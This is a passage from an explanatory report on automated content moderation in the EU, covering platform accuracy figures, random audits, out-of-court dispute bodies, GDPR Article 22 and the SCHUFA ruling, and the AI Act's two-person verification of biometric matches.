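Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. Complaints about removals don't measure recall, because people don't complain when their own prohibited posts stay online. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52% for its automated moderation in the EU, so the software missed almost half of what it should have caught. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which seems too low to be literally true.

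The platforms calculate these measures themselves, but complaints can sometimes provide a rough check. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that about 2.4% of its automated actions were wrong. At that rate, the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative would include about 6.2 million errors. But TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. That is more than the error rate predicts for all 259 million actions, including those nobody contested. The comparison is imperfect because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up or decisions that people made. Still, TikTok needs to explain who judged the automated decisions correct and how it chose the cases to check.

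### Why random audits are needed

To learn about the 990,000 removals that nobody appealed, someone has to draw a random sample of them and review it. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 and find 50 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The platform could then estimate that about 36,000 to 63,000 of the uncontested removals were wrong, compared with the 3,000 errors it had found through complaints. Reviewing 1,000 posts takes a tenth of the work of handling the 10,000 appeals.

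Reviewers should not see the software's decision beforehand, since people tend to go along with a verdict they have already seen. Some should come from outside the company, because a platform's own staff may share a mistaken reading of its rules. The sample should be large enough in each language to estimate accuracy separately. The DSA requires very large platforms to report accuracy by official language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

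Prohibited posts that the software fails to remove are harder to sample because they are rare. If one in 1,000 of the posts still online breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Auditors need a much larger sample, or they can sample more heavily from posts that the software rated as borderline and then correct their estimate for the oversampling.

Audits also have to be continuous. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A daily sample could reveal such a jump at once, whereas complaints arrive over weeks. Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These audits cover compliance with the DSA as a whole. The law should also specifically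 require the auditor to review a random sample of removals again, which it currently does not.

### Outside decisions that platforms can ignore

Few users go beyond the internal complaint. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Many of the decisions had nothing to do with the post, so this figure doesn't measure how often platforms were wrong about posts.

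Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions that the centre, a certified body in Ireland, made between April 2025 and March 2026. When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default, which it did in 72% of cases. Users won 88% of all cases, including defaults, and 59% of those in which the centre reviewed the content.

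| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after reviewing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Even the 59% may not be typical of all disputes. The true figure would be higher if platforms tend to withhold content when they expect to lose, and lower if they withhold it mostly in account cases, which they usually win. The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content behind most account suspensions. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. YouTube objected that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards for users' data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre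 have since agreed on how to share data.

The rules give a platform little reason to cooperate. A platform that withholds the content loses the dispute, but the decision doesn't bind it, so the account can stay suspended. A default decision also contains no finding about the post that the user could take to court. In some legal systems, by contrast, the winner can enforce a judgment against a party that doesn't respond to a claim.

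Platforms vary widely in how often they comply with the recommendations of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, report that platforms ended up handling content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, but in close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and under 7% of the time at Meta's platforms.

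Meta followed Appeals Centre decisions more often in an earlier period. RTÉ reported that up to August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of them, not counting cases where it did not respond.

Even when a platform complies and restores a post, the delay limits the remedy, because the post has lost the audience it would have had in the meantime. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, whereas an exchange that cancels mistaken trades tries to rule within the hour. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 had the picture back on Facebook in March 2026, which was probably soon enough for a portfolio. The pharmacist's warning would have been of little use by then.

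### When a person has to decide

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), software may remove a post on its own, and a person has to take part only if someone complains. Two other EU laws place the human decision at a different stage.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Losing one post would seldom be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account that provides someone's income might be.

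An organisation could try to avoid the prohibition by adding a person who always follows the software. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, neither company would be answerable under Article 22, because SCHUFA would not be making a decision and the lender's decision would not be automated.

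The ruling interprets the GDPR, but its reasoning would also help with complaints about posts under the DSA. If reviewers confirm the software's decision almost every time without examining the post, the software is in effect deciding the complaint, which Article 20 forbids.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the start of Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would make automated decisions easier to justify but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

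Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. As with the two sensors in the redesigned MCAS, the benefit of having two reviewers depends on their independence. Suppose a system wrongly matches ten faces and each reviewer would accept a wrong match 20% of the time. An average of 0.4 wrong matches remain if they judge independently (10 × 0.2²), but an average of two remain if the second reviewer trusts the first.

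The AI Act exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exclude many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most harm. The check was due to become mandatory in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for the Act's high-risk rules. The earlier date applies to biometric identification.

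The difference between the DSA and the AI Act makes sense given the number of decisions and the harm from a mistake. Platforms could not have two people check each of 794 million actions in half a year. They can also restore a post removed by mistake, while a night in a police cell cannot be undone. An account suspension falls between the two in harm, because it can deprive someone of income for months. Requiring a person to confirm suspensions of long-standing accounts before they take effect would add far less work than reviewing every post.

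### Whether appeals correct errors or lend legitimacy

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that individual appeals are a poor way to hold platforms accountable, because the most important decisions are about how the whole system is designed. On this view, appeals mainly make the system look fair, since a platform can offer every user a hearing without fixing its faulty software.

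The outside bodies' results lend this some support. Three civil society groups took more than 1,000 disputes about posts left online, mostly alleged hate speech, to the Appeals Centre, which ruled against the platforms in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform complied. Yet having the process in place can benefit the platforms. Eder and colleagues present external review as a way to make large-scale AI moderation "more accountable and sustainable", and the DSA lists carrying out outside decisions among the ways a very large platform can reduce its risks. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, the Appeals Centre began with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded. The Centre's record of ruling against Meta suggests that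 the grant did not make it lenient, but ignoring a ruling has few consequences for Meta.

Internal complaints led to almost 50 million reversals in two years, too many to dismiss the process as a show of fairness, even if some reversals did not correct errors. Outside bodies can also prompt a platform to reconsider. In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, the platform changed its decision at the start, before User Rights had to rule. This helped those users, but it also suggests that some platforms take a complaint seriously only when an outsider passes it on.

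The quality of the internal process is also in dispute. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaches the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission was concerned that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their case or supply evidence. If so, the pharmacist could ask for a review of her photograph but could not explain that it was a warning.

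The evidence so far supports appeals as a remedy for the people who use them. Appeals may also improve the software, but that depends on what a platform does after a reversal, which the standardised reports don't cover. If the pharmacist wins, the platform could search for other posts its software removed for the same reason and restore them without waiting for their authors to complain. Random audits before and after such a change would show whether the software had stopped mistaking warnings for sales.
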